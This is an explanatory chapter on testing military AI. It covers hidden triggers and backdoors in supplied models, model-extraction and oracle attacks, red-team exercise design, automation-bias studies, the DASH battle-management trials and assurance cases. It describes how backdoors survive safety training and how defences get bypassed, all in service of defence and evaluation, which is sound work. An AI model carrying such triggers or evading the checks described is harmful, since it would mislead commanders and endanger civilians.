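A headquarters rarely trains its own models. A dishonest supplier, or someone who has broken into an honest one, can deliver a model that already contains a hidden trigger. (The Pentagon's "supply-chain risk" label for Anthropic is a different matter.)

Vassilev and colleagues report that such triggers can survive the buyer's own training and even extra safety training. Engineers can't check a model's parameters for something malicious the way they can read a program's code. A language model can also appear harmless at full precision but behave harmfully once compressed, which is another reason to test the exact copy that troops will use.

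Signed records tracking the model from the developer to the headquarters are fairly cheap and show whether anyone swapped it on the way. They don't help if the developer's own systems were compromised. Specialists can inspect the model for triggers, but most methods were designed for image classifiers with a fixed trigger pattern. One general method requires training thousands of other models for comparison. Theorists have described triggers that no test could detect, though it isn't clear that anyone could use them in practice.

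The headquarters could also run a second model from another supplier and send an analyst the cases where the two models disagree. This roughly doubles the computing bill and gives the analyst more work. The check fails if both suppliers trained on the same poisoned data.

### The software around the model

The model depends on databases, networks, user accounts and displays. An intruder who can change a label on the commander's map doesn't need to fool the model. Shipp and colleagues complained in 2020 that most research on defences covered only the model and not the engineering around it.

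Ordinary software flaws may also get easier to find. *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, was worried about companies releasing what he called "cyber weapons", such as Anthropic's Mythos. That same week, a White House order set up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity.

Someone who can ask the system enough questions may learn about its training data or build a working copy of the system. The TAID Working Group calls these oracle attacks and warns that they could let an enemy degrade the system when the enemy chooses. The training data might also reveal which places an army has been watching.

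Hosting the system on a closed network with strict logins and good logs keeps most outsiders away, but it can slow updates and does little to stop an insider with a valid account. Administrators can make the model harder to copy by limiting the number of questions each user may ask or by hiding its confidence scores. But hiding the scores from everyone would harm analysts, who need them to judge how far to rely on each answer.

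If all this fails, the staff can fall back on another method, such as having analysts work from the original images, provided the analysts have stayed in practice and someone notices the attack. The enemy may even want the headquarters to switch the software off, since staff who planned on having it will be slower without it.

The TAID Working Group concludes that no single defence covers every vulnerability and that a mixture probably works better, although defences can reduce the system's overall performance.

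### What defensive programmes have found

The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran an early programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). Shipp and colleagues counted it among the field's successes in 2020, along with TrojAI, an intelligence-community programme on hidden triggers. GARD's researchers released a public testbed and toolbox so that other groups could attack their own defences before relying on them.

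Stronger tests were badly needed, because researchers had often tested their defences only against weak or familiar attacks. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study in which a team designed new attacks to target 13 published defences and got past all of them.

*Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes SABER, DARPA's current programme, as a 24-month plan to build a red team and have it attack military systems in a series of realistic exercises. Proposals were due in May 2025, so the work should continue into 2027. DARPA's public descriptions contain no results. The systems are autonomous ground and air vehicles, so the lessons will probably apply more to image recognition than to a language model that drafts plans.

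DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* states that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and that the risks to battlefield AI therefore "remain largely unknown", which is why the program exists. Attacks that work in the laboratory, where researchers control the data and can often see inside the model, might fail in the field because of dust, distance or bad light. This is only slightly reassuring, because people outside the military already try to fool AI when they can gain from it. One American identity-checking service counted more than 80,000 attempts to get past its face recognition in the second half of 2020.

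The Pentagon has also run red-teaming exercises on language models. In a pilot it announced in January 2025, more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tried out three models on two medical tasks and recorded over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases. Ordinary users can therefore find a lot of problems, but the total doesn't measure how often the models fail, because it depends on how many things people tried.

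### Running a red-team exercise

Red-teaming is authorised testing in which people try to make a system fail. The organisers should start with the system's role statement and decide which outcomes would be worst, such as a hospital disappearing from the map. They then list which of the four entry points the team may use. The team should work on a separate copy of the system so that the test can't damage a live operation.

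Next, the organisers decide how much the team may know. In a white-box test, the team sees everything, including the model's parameters. In a black-box test, it can only submit inputs and see the results, and a gray-box test falls in between. SABER's organisers plan to give out different amounts of information to measure the effect of access, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). The team will also have to consider effects on more than one sensor.

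An enemy can download the open-weight models that the Pentagon now uses, and attacks designed on one model often work on another. At least one round of the exercise should therefore be white-box, with the attacking team given full access to the model.

The usual measure is the attack success rate:

Attack success rate = attacks that produced the harmful result / attacks tried

The team should also run the same cases without the attack, since the model would have got some of them wrong anyway. Shipp and colleagues point out that some categories are easier to attack than others, so the cases should be a random sample instead of a few impressive examples.

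A low attack success rate can still be dangerous if the enemy can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts works is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. Testers should therefore report how many attempts each success took, whether the staff noticed, and how bad the worst result was.

Each weakness then needs a fix and a named person responsible for it. The best fix may be to remove a permission rather than change the model. Afterwards, the team should repeat the old attacks, try new ones designed with the fix in mind, and rerun the ordinary accuracy tests, as after any other update.

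### A fix that harms ordinary accuracy

The numbers in this example are invented. A detector sorts vehicles into military and civilian, and misclassifies 5 per cent of ordinary images. A red team attacks it with altered images and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The developer retrains the detector on hostile examples. The success rate of the same attacks falls to 20 per cent, but the error rate on ordinary images rises to 9 per cent. When the red team learns about the fix and changes its attacks, it succeeds 45 per cent of the time.

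| | Before the fix | After the fix, old attacks | After the fix, new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on ordinary images | 5% | 9% | 9% |
| Wrong on attacked images | 60% | 20% | 45% |
| Mistakes per 1,000 images if the enemy attacks 2% of them | 61 | 92 | 97 |
| Mistakes per 1,000 images if the enemy attacks 20% of them | 160 | 112 | 162 |

If a is the share of images that the enemy attacks, the total error rate is:

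(1 − a) × ordinary error rate + a × attack success rate

The fix reduces the total number of mistakes only when the enemy uses the old attacks on more than about 9 per cent of images, or the new ones on more than about 21 per cent. Retesting only with the old attacks would make the fix look far better than it is.

The enemy also chooses a, the share of images that are attacked, and may lower it once attacks work less well. If the fix brought a down from 20 per cent to 2 per cent, the detector would make 97 mistakes instead of 160. The headquarters can't know in advance whether attacks will fall, and if they do, the fall might have some other cause.

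Some mistakes also matter more than others. If most of the new errors on ordinary images are tractors that the detector labels as army trucks, the fix puts farmers at risk to find more disguised vehicles. The headquarters could keep the old detector and send an analyst every image on which the two versions disagree. That would be safer if the analyst had time to check them all.

### What a pass doesn't show

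If a red team tries 299 attacks and they all fail, that supports a claimed failure rate below 1 per cent, just as 299 accuracy trials without an error would. But the claim covers only attacks like those the team thought of, with the access and time it had. An enemy needs only one successful attack and may think of better ones than the team did.

Hidden triggers are the clearest example of a weakness that testing can miss. If the trigger is a marking that appears in none of the test images, even a million correct answers won't reveal it.

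There is also a theoretical reason for caution with language models. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that if a model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt will trigger that behaviour. Training that makes the behaviour rarer doesn't remove the prompt. They still think testing beforehand is worthwhile, because it can close off many routes of attack and make an attack take more effort than it is worth. That argument is stronger when the attacker is a small armed group than when it is a state that can spend years on the problem.

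Red-teaming gives much stronger evidence when it finds a weakness than when it doesn't. An officer who receives a clean report should ask who was on the team, how long they had, what they could see and which entry points they didn't test. The officer should also ask what would happen if the model were fooled anyway. If the model has permission to remove a site from the no-strike list, someone should take that permission away, however well it did in the exercise.

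## Testing the people and the AI together

A detector can pass its accuracy tests, the officer using it can be good at her job, and the two may still make worse decisions together than one of them would alone. The officer has to judge when the detector is right, which is a different skill from spotting trucks. The detector may also make errors on the same pictures she finds hard. A blurred image that the software gets wrong will often leave her unsure, and people tend to defer to the software when unsure.

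Automation bias can cause commission errors (following wrong advice) and omission errors (failing to act because the system gave no alert). The Central Command staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence were at risk of omission errors. Michael Hay, a US Army research psychologist writing for the Modern War Institute, describes NASA experiments in which some flight crews used electronic checklists with automated cues and others used paper. When the cues were wrong, the crews with the electronic version followed them more often. They also talked to each other less before deciding, which a test of the checklist or of one pilot alone would have missed.

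### What to measure

Testers need to know the accuracy of the officers alone, the AI alone, and the officers with the AI's advice, all on the same set of cases. Each officer should see a given case only once, so some officers get it with the advice and others without.

They should also record how long each decision takes, what share of the wrong advice officers accept and what share of the right advice they reject. For yes-or-no decisions, those last two shares determine how accurate the pair is:

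Accuracy of the pair = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)c

Here a is the AI's accuracy, r is the share of its right recommendations that the officer rejects, and c is the share of its wrong recommendations that she rejects. The officer and the AI together are more accurate than the AI alone only if (1 − a)c is greater than ar. This gets harder to achieve as the AI improves, even for a good officer. If the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, she has to be more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. If it is right 99 per cent of the time, she has to be more than 99 times as likely.

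She may still be worth having, because the mistakes she prevents can be much worse than the ones she adds.

### Reviewing 1,000 recommendations

In a hypothetical example, a system recommends 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong. Careful reviewers catch 80 per cent of the wrong targets but also reject 10 per cent of the right ones. Hurried reviewers catch 20 per cent of the wrong targets and reject 2 per cent of the right ones.

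| | No review | Careful review | Hurried review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets that get through | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Right targets rejected | 0 | 95 | 19 |
| Correct decisions out of 1,000 | 950 | 895 | 941 |

Careful review has the lowest overall accuracy, but it lets through 40 fewer wrong targets than no review, while missing 95 more real ones. It is the better choice if a wrong strike is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a missed target (95 ÷ 40), and most commanders would put the ratio far higher. If a trial had reported only overall accuracy, its results would have supported removing the reviewers.

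The time available probably determines which kind of review a headquarters gets. If one person had to review all 1,000 recommendations in 24 hours without a break, each would get 86 seconds. In that time, an officer might confirm that a file is complete, but she is unlikely to find a recent image and check it for a playground.

### Experiments with civilians

Much of the evidence on how people use this kind of advice comes from civilians. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an adversary's. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge, and the picture hid some or all of the aircraft's features. After answering, most got advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answers. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

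People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds that allowed it. After advice from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Telling people that the AI had undergone "extensive testing and training" raised the rate of changing answers by less than two percentage points.

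These figures count every changed answer, including the sensible changes, so they don't directly measure bias. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to take advice from anyone.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which a robot gave people worthless advice. In a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. The robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile. The first experiment had 135 participants from a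 university sample, and the second had 423 online participants.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. Their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the first and from 65 to 41 per cent in the second, which is worse than tossing a coin. Someone who is right 65 per cent of the time, but gives in whenever a random objector disagrees, will be right in only 35 per cent of the disputed cases.

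Participants reversed their decisions even though the robot had told them it could make mistakes. Its appearance made little difference, as people reversed 65 per cent of the time with a plain text box and 68 per cent of the time with a talking humanoid. A headquarters therefore can't expect to solve the problem with a disclaimer or a less friendly interface.

The participants never learned whether they had been right, so they could not discover that the robot's advice was guesswork. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task looked nothing like real targeting. The experiment shows how far people will defer when they are unsure and get no feedback. Staff who choose targets are often in that position, because they may not learn for months who was in a building.

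People seem more likely to give in when they are unsure. In the first of those experiments, participants who stuck to their answer had been 66 per cent confident in it on average, compared with 49 per cent for those who gave in. Australian experiments from 2024 fit this pattern. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues had people decide whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labelled what was on the screen. In fairly simple scenes, where people trusted their own eyes, the labels made no significant difference. A trial that uses only easy cases may therefore make the person and the AI together look safer than they are.

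### Do soldiers do better?

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education (*What is Human in Judgment*, 2026). According to Defense One (2026), the cadets were less than half as likely to make an automation-bias error and scored almost twice as high on AI knowledge.

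That is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that military education made the difference. West Point selects its students, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. The public took the test at least 22 months before the cadets did, when chatbots were newer and fewer people had seen one make something up. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't definitively show that training was the cause.

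In other fields, professional training doesn't reliably stop people from trusting AI too much. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a review of AI's risks in clinical work, cites a randomised trial in which physicians who used a language model to help with diagnosis showed significant automation bias, relying on the model even when it was wrong.

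*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied a longer relationship. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a simulated command post, 41 with a robot assistant and 21 with a human one. They were then given a fictional war scenario in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. Each cadet made a choice, received written advice to minimise total deaths, and chose again.

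Almost half of the cadets changed their choice, 20 of the 41 advised by a robot and 10 of the 21 advised by a human. The assistant then recommended the opposite, which would protect civilians but lose more soldiers. Of those 30 cadets, 28 changed again, and 16 returned to their original choice.

The dilemma had no correct answer, so changing sides wasn't necessarily an error. But the rates were nearly identical, so without the human assistant for comparison, the researchers could have mistaken an ordinary response to advice for a special weakness for machines. If a headquarters runs a trial and finds that its officers accept 40 per cent of the AI's wrong advice, it should also measure how much they accept from a human adviser, such as a captain.

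### The Air Force's DASH trials

In 2025 the US Air Force ran the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments with serving personnel. The experiments tested software that helps battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The Air Force claimed that in the first experiment AI made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

The second experiment involved matching weapons to targets. Human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). A general on the project said that not all of the AI's plans were viable, and that its mistakes were subtle, like failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. The official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts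 battle management speed and accuracy*, says the software was about as accurate as the humans. Both accounts can be true, since the humans also made mistakes.

Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No staff could read them all, so a trial also needs to test how the software ranks them.

In the third experiment, which had the most impressive results, the best tool produced plans in under a minute, and 97 per cent of them were viable and tactically valid. Human planners from the United States, Canada and Britain took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

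This compares the best of several tools with the typical human result. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, gave more caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. The data were unclassified approximations of the figures participants normally use. The company that scored 97 per cent had cleaned every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. A headquarters under attack may have nobody free to do that. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a workable plan, and Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operations.

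The 97 per cent also doesn't show that developers had solved the problem with weather. Weather had caused the kind of error the general described in the second experiment, but the simulation for the third couldn't fully include it, so people added effects such as closed airfields by hand.

The bigger gap is that the published figures mostly describe what the machines and the people produced separately. They don't include how many of the machines' bad plans the officers accepted, or how many good ones they rejected. The Air Force Research Laboratory collected data on operators' performance and workload during the second experiment, so it may be able to supply some of the missing figures. Instead, the public has testimony about trust. One lieutenant said she had arrived sceptical, found that some of the AI's plans were "about 80% solutions", and came to trust the system more. Her trust may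 be well placed, but she could have come to trust the system just as easily if she had missed a few of its mistakes.

### A trial for one headquarters

A headquarters has to test its own staff with its own system, and the main difficulty is getting enough wrong recommendations to measure how often staff accept them. Suppose the AI is wrong 5 per cent of the time and an officer reviews 100 cases, so she sees about five wrong recommendations. If she accepts two of the five, the best estimate of her acceptance rate for wrong advice is 40 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 85 per cent, which is too wide to show whether she usually catches the AI's mistakes.

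If testers plant 30 errors among the 100 cases, officers will soon notice that the system is often wrong and start checking everything. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. A trial full of mistakes will therefore make officers look more vigilant than they would be after weeks of using a system that is rarely wrong.

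A better but slower method is to plant a few errors in each day of a long exercise and combine the results from many officers. The errors should include omissions, such as a clinic that the system fails to mark, as well as wrong recommendations. Hay wants the Army to run such studies at its combat training centres, where units already practise under pressure, and to compare tired units with rested ones. He would also vary the display, showing some soldiers a ranked list and others confidence scores or colours. The studies would take up training time, but the laboratory results are a poor substitute because none of the participants had been awake for 30 hours.

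### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

Explanations are the most popular safeguard, but they can make over-reliance worse. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* warns that the fluency of language models can add to this effect.

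The danger is greatest when an explanation is easy to read but hard to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues showed in 2023 that explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make it easier to verify the answer. For example, a hurried officer may agree with a paragraph arguing that a building is probably a barracks because it has a parade ground. A dated satellite image with a box around the supposed parade ground would let her see that it has goalposts and is probably a sports field.

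Better displays may also change how much people trust the system without helping them make better decisions. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes a study in which trust in military AI varied with the information on the interface and with how much people thought was at stake. A developer who reports that a new display increased trust still has to show that officers caught more errors.

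Showing people a model's confidence helps a little, if the scores match how often the model is right. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found in 2020 that it helped people adjust their trust from case to case but wasn't enough on its own to improve their decisions. A person who knows nothing beyond what the model knows can do little with a score of 60 per cent except look for more information elsewhere, which takes time.

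Participants in the aircraft, drone and command-post experiments all recorded their own judgement before they saw the AI's advice, and many still changed their answers. The practice may have helped, but those studies had no group that saw the advice first for comparison. Holbrook and colleagues cite research by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures that force people to think, such as a period of deliberation before the AI's answer appears, reduced over-trust, though the task was planning healthy meals. Having officers record a first judgement is still worth the effort for important decisions, because it gives the headquarters data on when they change their minds and whether they were right to.

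More direct evidence supports planting errors in training. In a 2008 experiment, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey exposed some people to an aid's failures while they were learning to use it. Those people later checked its advice more thoroughly, though not always thoroughly enough. Airport scanners similarly insert false images of weapons into the images of passengers' bags. A headquarters should plant errors only in exercises, since a fake target that ended up on a real target list could get someone killed.

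Classroom training is less certain to help. If Horowitz and Kahn's curve is right, a one-hour introduction to AI could move soldiers from wariness to overconfidence, although the curve is based on comparing different people, not on testing the same people before and after a course. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found in 2000 that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Soldiers also need to learn how their particular system fails, and they may get little help from its maker. A former senior military official told Defense One (2026) that the big AI companies might have "only one or two" people on site to help day-to-day users, if any.

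The same study by Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to follow wrong automated directions and to miss events that the automation didn't report, so simply adding a second reviewer may not help. In the example with 50 wrong targets, one reviewer who catches 80 per cent would let ten through, and a second who is equally accurate and works independently would cut that to two. If the second reviewer sees that the first has approved a target and catches only one in ten of the remaining errors, nine would get through. Two independent reviewers with a veto each would also reject about 180 right targets instead of 95. The headquarters should therefore reserve independent double review for the most serious decisions.

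The case for slower decisions rests more on arithmetic than on experiments. When Horowitz and Kahn made the aircraft task harder, people changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often, but the harder rounds had both less time and a more obscured picture, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of time. Nobody has shown how many minutes an officer needs to judge a target suggested by an AI. A headquarters could find out by giving reviewers one, five and fifteen minutes in an exercise and counting the planted errors they catch. It could then set a minimum review time for strikes near civilians on targets that can't move, where waiting usually does the least harm.

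### Too little trust also costs lives

In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation found that crew members misreported what the ship's Aegis combat system showed, for instance by calling out that the climbing airliner was descending. Kahn and colleagues use the case as an example of deadly under-reliance, because Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgement. The misreporting is closer to misreading a machine than to distrusting it, but the people on the aircraft would have lived if the crew had relied on the system's data.

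The opposite error has also killed people. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which failures of the Patriot air-defence missile system's automated identification and a habit of defaulting to the automated settings led to three deaths. Neither case supports a general rule about trusting machines more or less.

Aversion to AI also appears in quieter work, such as assessing cyber threats. *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* describes an experiment in which 57 computer-science students judged recommendations about such threats. They tended to disagree with a recommendation when they believed it came from an AI, though students with more security expertise were more willing to agree. Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people also distrust a system more after it fails, even if it is normally very reliable. A headquarters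 that has just had a scandal may therefore start rejecting good advice.

The strongest argument for more trust is that human judgement is often poor as well. If the DASH results held up in real operations, a commander who refused the best tool would be choosing plans that fail about half the time over plans that nearly always work, and troops could die as a result. Such losses are easy to overlook. Kahn and colleagues note that people usually blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same.

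Hay describes an opposing incentive to accept the AI's advice. A commander who follows his own judgement and is wrong may look reckless, while one who followed the AI can say that he used the most advanced tool available. Officers may therefore gain more in their careers from accepting the AI's advice than from being right. The DASH results justify larger trials with ordinary data and real weather, but they don't yet justify telling officers to defer to the AI. If a trial shows that officers reject too much good advice, the remedy is to show them which kinds of case the system gets right, since a general instruction to trust it would also make them accept more of its mistakes.

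### Losing the skill to check

An officer who lets software do a task for long enough may get worse at it. Hay argues that constant help from AI will erode soldiers' critical thinking. He cites preliminary studies in education and cognitive science in which people who relied heavily on AI put less effort into solving problems. His warning is plausible, but these studies did not measure the effect on targeting staffs.

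In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in about 28 per cent of patients before its introduction and about 22 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods and didn't assign doctors at random, so something else may explain the drop. Still, if experienced doctors can lose some of their skill within months, imagery analysts probably can too.

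Analysts who had lost their skill would be less able to take over when the system goes down, and worse at catching its errors while it is running. New staff might never develop the skill, because the software would have done the work since their first day.

A headquarters can check whether its analysts are losing skill by testing them without the AI before it arrives, and again every few months on new cases of equal difficulty. If their accuracy drops from 80 to 70 per cent, they need regular shifts without the AI, much as soldiers still practise with a map and compass in case GPS fails. Those shifts will be slower, and a busy staff will want to cancel them, so the commander has to schedule them and accept the delay as part of using the AI.

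## Building the assurance case and keeping it valid in use

After testing, a headquarters has error rates for each kind of terrain, a red-team report and the results of a trial with its own analysts. An officer still has to decide whether to field the system, and can't do so from these results alone.

An assurance case is the usual way to turn test results into a decision about whether to use a system. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptable for a stated use within its operating limits. Engineers have long written similar documents, called safety cases, for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants.

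### The parts of a case

An assurance case starts with a claim, such as "few of the vehicles this software nominates are civilian". The evidence is mostly test results. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and it is easy to leave out because the link can seem obvious. For example, four hundred summer images support a claim about summer, but extending that claim to October requires a reason. The assumptions are whatever has to stay true for the argument to work, and the known gaps are the things nobody has tested.

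In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked in the Pentagon's AI office, use the same top-level claim for every military AI system. The claim is that the system, if used within its stated limits, will do its job "without introducing unacceptable risks" for as long as it is in service. No test can establish how much risk is acceptable, so a person has to choose a limit, preferably before seeing the test results.

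A single assurance case also brings together specialists who otherwise work separately. Kapusta and colleagues describe a robot that passes two separate reviews. Security testers look for familiar software flaws, and a safety board checks that the mechanical parts are reliable. Neither group asks whether a doctored sensor image could make the robot move dangerously.

### A short case for a target-ranking aid

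Suppose a headquarters wants software that ranks vehicles in daytime drone video over one river valley. Analysts check each vehicle the software nominates against a second source before passing it to the officer who approves strikes. The officer requires that fewer than 2 per cent of the vehicles passed on be civilian, and will do further checks on all of them. The numbers in this example are invented.

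| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts find more military vehicles with the aid | In an exercise they found 41 of 50 hidden vehicles with it and 29 of 50 without it | The enemy hides vehicles much as the exercise's opposing force did | New kinds of netting |
| Few nominations are civilian | 12 of 400 test nominations, each from a different flight, were civilian | Civilian traffic is about as heavy as in the tests | Harvest and winter |
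| The second source catches most of those mistakes | It caught 27 of 30 in the exercise | It is independent of the drone video | Bad weather |
| Analysts have time to check | Three analysts checked 16 nominations each per day | Three analysts are on duty, and the aid sends no more than 48 nominations a day | A second week without rest |

The argument joins the middle two claims. About 3 per cent of nominations are civilian, and about 10 per cent of those get past the second source:

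0.03 × 0.10 = 0.003, or 0.3 per cent

At 48 nominations a day, that is about one civilian vehicle a week. The samples are small, so a cautious officer would use the worse end of each margin of error. At 95 per cent confidence, the share of civilian nominations could be as high as 4.8 per cent, and the second source could miss as many as 24 per cent of them. Multiplying the two gives a little over 1 per cent, which is still within the limit.

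A reviewer then raises defeaters, the specialists' term for objections that would undermine a claim. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) examines 171 AI-written defeaters for two industrial assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and the other for the system that protects CERN's particle collider. The sample objections state what is wrong, where in the case it applies and why it matters. One objection to the CERN case is that it relies entirely on one system to detect a dangerous loss of the particle beam.

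The reviewer's objection to the ranking aid could take the same form:

- **What:** The reviewer traced 50 nominations. For 20 of them, the "second source" was a report that another unit had written after watching the same drone video.
- **Where:** The claim that the second source catches most mistakes.
- **Why:** A tractor that looks like an army truck to the software may look like one to the other unit as well, so their agreement proves very little.

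If the second source catches nothing in those 40 per cent of cases, the share of civilian vehicles that reach the officer becomes:

0.6 × 0.3% + 0.4 × 3% = about 1.4 per cent

That is roughly two civilian vehicles every three days instead of one a week. The cautious figure rises to about 2.6 per cent, which is over the limit, so the claim fails.

Retraining the detector wouldn't fix this, because the fault is in the check, so the headquarters changes how the aid is used. The aid may put a vehicle forward for a strike only if the second source is a different kind of sensor or a person who saw the vehicle directly. For the other vehicles, about 19 a day, analysts may use the ranking only to decide where to look next. The commander has to accept that some real launchers will escape while the analysts look.

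*Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reasoning behind each objection, the assumption it depends on and how severe its effect could be. People who dismiss an objection should also record why. At a busy headquarters, the reasons for dismissal may be the more useful record, because an officer in a hurry will be tempted to dismiss an objection that takes 19 targets a day off the list.

### Prepare, establish, maintain

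Kapusta and colleagues divide the work into three phases. In the first, preparing for assurance, the developers describe the mission, the system, its users and its foreseeable misuse. They also write the claims, decide what evidence will count and who will review it, and plan how to keep the case valid after fielding. The 2 per cent limit should be set in this phase, because an officer who chose it after seeing the results could pick a number the system had already met.

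This phase depends on knowing which parts of the product use AI. *Safe and Effective* (2025), by the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends contracts that require suppliers to disclose this, so that users and testers aren't left with "hidden AI". It also recommends that operators work with developers from early on, when mistakes are cheapest to fix.

To establish assurance, a team plans an assessment, carries it out, analyses the results, makes improvements and checks that they worked. Reviewers then examine the case, and the people responsible accept it or send it back. The team may repeat these steps many times.

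The assurance case remains valid only while someone monitors the system, collects complaints from operators, controls which version each unit runs, and handles incidents. The headquarters also has to reassess the system at regular intervals, after major changes, and whenever an unexpected risk appears. Any of these reassessments can send the system back to an earlier phase.

Kapusta and colleagues set no pass marks, prescribe no test methods and assign no roles in their framework, and they admit that programmes need more detail before they can apply it. Some of this flexibility is sensible, since a supply planner and a target detector need different limits. But the framework has developers set the criteria that others will use to express confidence in their system. Developers who want to finish on time have a reason to choose easy criteria, so the headquarters should set the limits for the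 harms it cares about most.

### Readiness criteria and the ten-step process

Armed forces already rate new technology on a readiness scale from 1 (someone has observed the basic principles) to 9 (the system has worked in real operations). In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) argue that this scale suits hardware better than AI. An AI model could reach level 7 (a prototype tried in an operational setting) and still fail when its inputs differ from its training data.

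They propose five additional criteria:

- alignment, meaning that the system's behaviour matches the commander's goals and rules
- justified confidence, which comes from testing
- governance
- data readiness
- human readiness

They call two of these "levels" but don't define a numbered scale for any of them. A system should normally satisfy all five, but leaders may field one with a known shortfall if the need is urgent.

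The European Defence Agency's process has ten levels, from 0 (a research idea) to 9 (monitoring in use), with a review after each. At level 5 the new model runs beside the existing one without affecting decisions, and it does so again at level 8 to expose problems with live data. Developers also have to explain how they divided an endless range of possible situations into test scenarios, and analyse the risks of the situations they left out.

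| Proposal | What it requires that the others don't | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Kapusta and colleagues' three phases | A written argument that links each claim to evidence and that the people responsible must accept | Pass marks, test methods and roles |
| Browne and Bailey's five criteria | Human readiness as a condition of fielding, with evidence that users know the system's limits and can intervene | Numbered levels and fixed thresholds |
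| European Defence Agency's ten steps | A fixed sequence of reviews, and a written analysis of the risks in untested scenarios | A single argument that joins the evidence, and most of the users' training |

The three are easy to combine. A programme could use the ten steps as its schedule and the five criteria to check for missing subjects, then put the results into one assurance case. Browne and Bailey make a similar suggestion, that the Pentagon could require an "AI safety case" report for every AI component it deploys.

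Combining them wouldn't solve a problem that Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) has described. Engineers can check ordinary software against detailed requirements for each small part, but AI differs sharply in this respect, and the regulator warns that the resulting risks may be difficult to quantify in a safety case. It says it can't yet prescribe a solution without "architectural mitigation", which means designing the surrounding system to contain the AI's mistakes. The independent second source in the ranking aid's case is a simple example, because a wrong label from the detector can't put a vehicle on the strike list by itself.

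### Paper safety

The strongest criticism of assurance cases is that people write them to get approval. On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, says in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that it "missed obvious risks".

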